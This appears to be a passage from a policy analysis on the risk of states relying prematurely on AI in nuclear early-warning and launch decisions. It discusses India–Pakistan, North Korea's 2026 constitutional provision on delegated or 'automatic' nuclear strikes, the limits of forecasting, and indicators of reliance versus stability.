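India and Pakistan are neighbors, so a missile fired by one could reach the other in much less than the thirty minutes it would take between Russia and the United States. Neither would have much time to correct a false warning. Horowitz thinks automation might tempt Pakistan, and Schwartz and Horowitz count Pakistan's conduct in the 1999 Kargil War as an attempt at nuclear blackmail.

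Saalman finds that India's official statements on military AI mostly concern border incursions, terrorism and conventional war. Among India's uses of AI, she lists warship management, software that evaluates threat patterns, and uncrewed underwater vehicles for surveillance and strikes. She also finds signs that India uses AI to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles, but that does not give AI a role in launch decisions. The conventional systems matter more because Pakistan could see them as a way to find or attack its nuclear forces.

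China complicates any attempt to build trust between India and Pakistan. Geist and Lohn point out that India competes with both China and Pakistan. Sensors that India buys to watch China could alarm Pakistan, and India might refuse to tell Pakistan about them for fear that China would learn the sensors' weaknesses.

Premature reliance is a serious danger if either state adds AI to its warning system, but there is little public evidence about whether either plans to. Both support human control over nuclear use in principle, so a joint statement that also covered warning systems would be a modest first step.

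### North Korea

North Korea has the strongest motive to automate. Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) estimates that the country has about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on North Korean launchers and leaders. Kim Jong Un called for AI in national defense at a Workers' Party congress in 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026).

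North Korea revised its constitution in March and put the text online in November, as Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution*. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organization. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* links the change to the US seizure of Venezuela's president and the Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, both early in 2026. It also quotes a provision requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack threatens the nuclear command system.

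That headline is misleading if readers take "automatic" to mean that a computer would launch the missiles, since the provision could equally be a standing order to officers. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), from a US-based group that studies North Korea, says the new provision probably makes existing plans public, because a 2022 law had already provided for delegation. That also makes it less likely that events in Venezuela and Iran prompted the plans, although they may have made Kim keener to publicise them.

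A leader who fears decapitation can delegate launch authority to officers instead of automating it. Kim's willingness to consider delegation is weak evidence that he would rather rely on loyal officers than on a machine. But he also wants tight control, and the Institute for the Study of War says it is unclear whether he would delegate in practice. If he began to distrust his officers, he might find automation more attractive. North Korea is therefore the most likely of these states to accept an immature system, and the stability scenario is very unlikely there while it rejects talks with South Korea.

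### What forecasts can and cannot tell

Forecasts of nuclear risk depend heavily on the exact question asked. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that US intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. That estimate had nothing to do with AI, and repeating it without the condition would greatly exaggerate the risk.

Forecasts of AI progress have a different weakness. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace that asked AI researchers when AI would reach certain milestones. The average respondent expected AI to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, and answers ranged from about 15 to almost 85. AI was doing such research by 2026. This is a reason to distrust long estimates of when AI will mature. But success in mathematics is weak evidence about nuclear warning, because nobody can check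 in advance how a warning system will perform in a real attack, whereas people and computers can check a proof.

A useful forecasting question would concern something observable by a fixed date, such as whether a nuclear-armed state will publicly acknowledge by the end of 2035 that it raised its nuclear alert level because of an error by an AI system. Forecasters might still give a low probability more because they expect states to keep such errors secret than because they trust the software.

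### Signs to watch for

In all four cases, some premature reliance is more likely than the full stability scenario over the next few years. It would probably be too much trust in warnings or advice, and it need not lead to war. The signs in the table would strengthen or weaken this judgment. Arms Control Today recommends measures including regular reporting and independent audits.

| What to watch | Sign of premature reliance | Sign of stability |
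|---|---|---|
| **Introduction of new systems** | A government puts AI into service during a crisis or before testing ends | It runs the AI beside the old system for years first |
| **Warning crews** | It cuts the number of officers on duty | Officers keep separate sensor readings and time to compare them |
| **Launch plans** | Faster warning leads to faster launch | States move away from prompt retaliation |
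| **Accidents** | A government hides them or blames its rival | It reports them through an agreed channel |
| **Openness** | Leaders threaten automatic retaliation | Officials report regularly on their use of AI, and independent auditors check it |

No single sign would settle which scenario is more likely, since governments can stage reassuring gestures and bluff about automation. The strongest evidence for stability would be hard to fake. For example, cooperation would look considerably more likely if a government promptly admitted an accident with an autonomous system and shared data that its rival could check. Premature reliance would look less likely if, over years of tests, independent teams fooled a warning system no more often than they fooled its human operators. A state's public claim that it had activated automatic nuclear launch would make premature reliance look more likely,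 even if nobody could confirm it, because rivals would have to plan as though it might be true.
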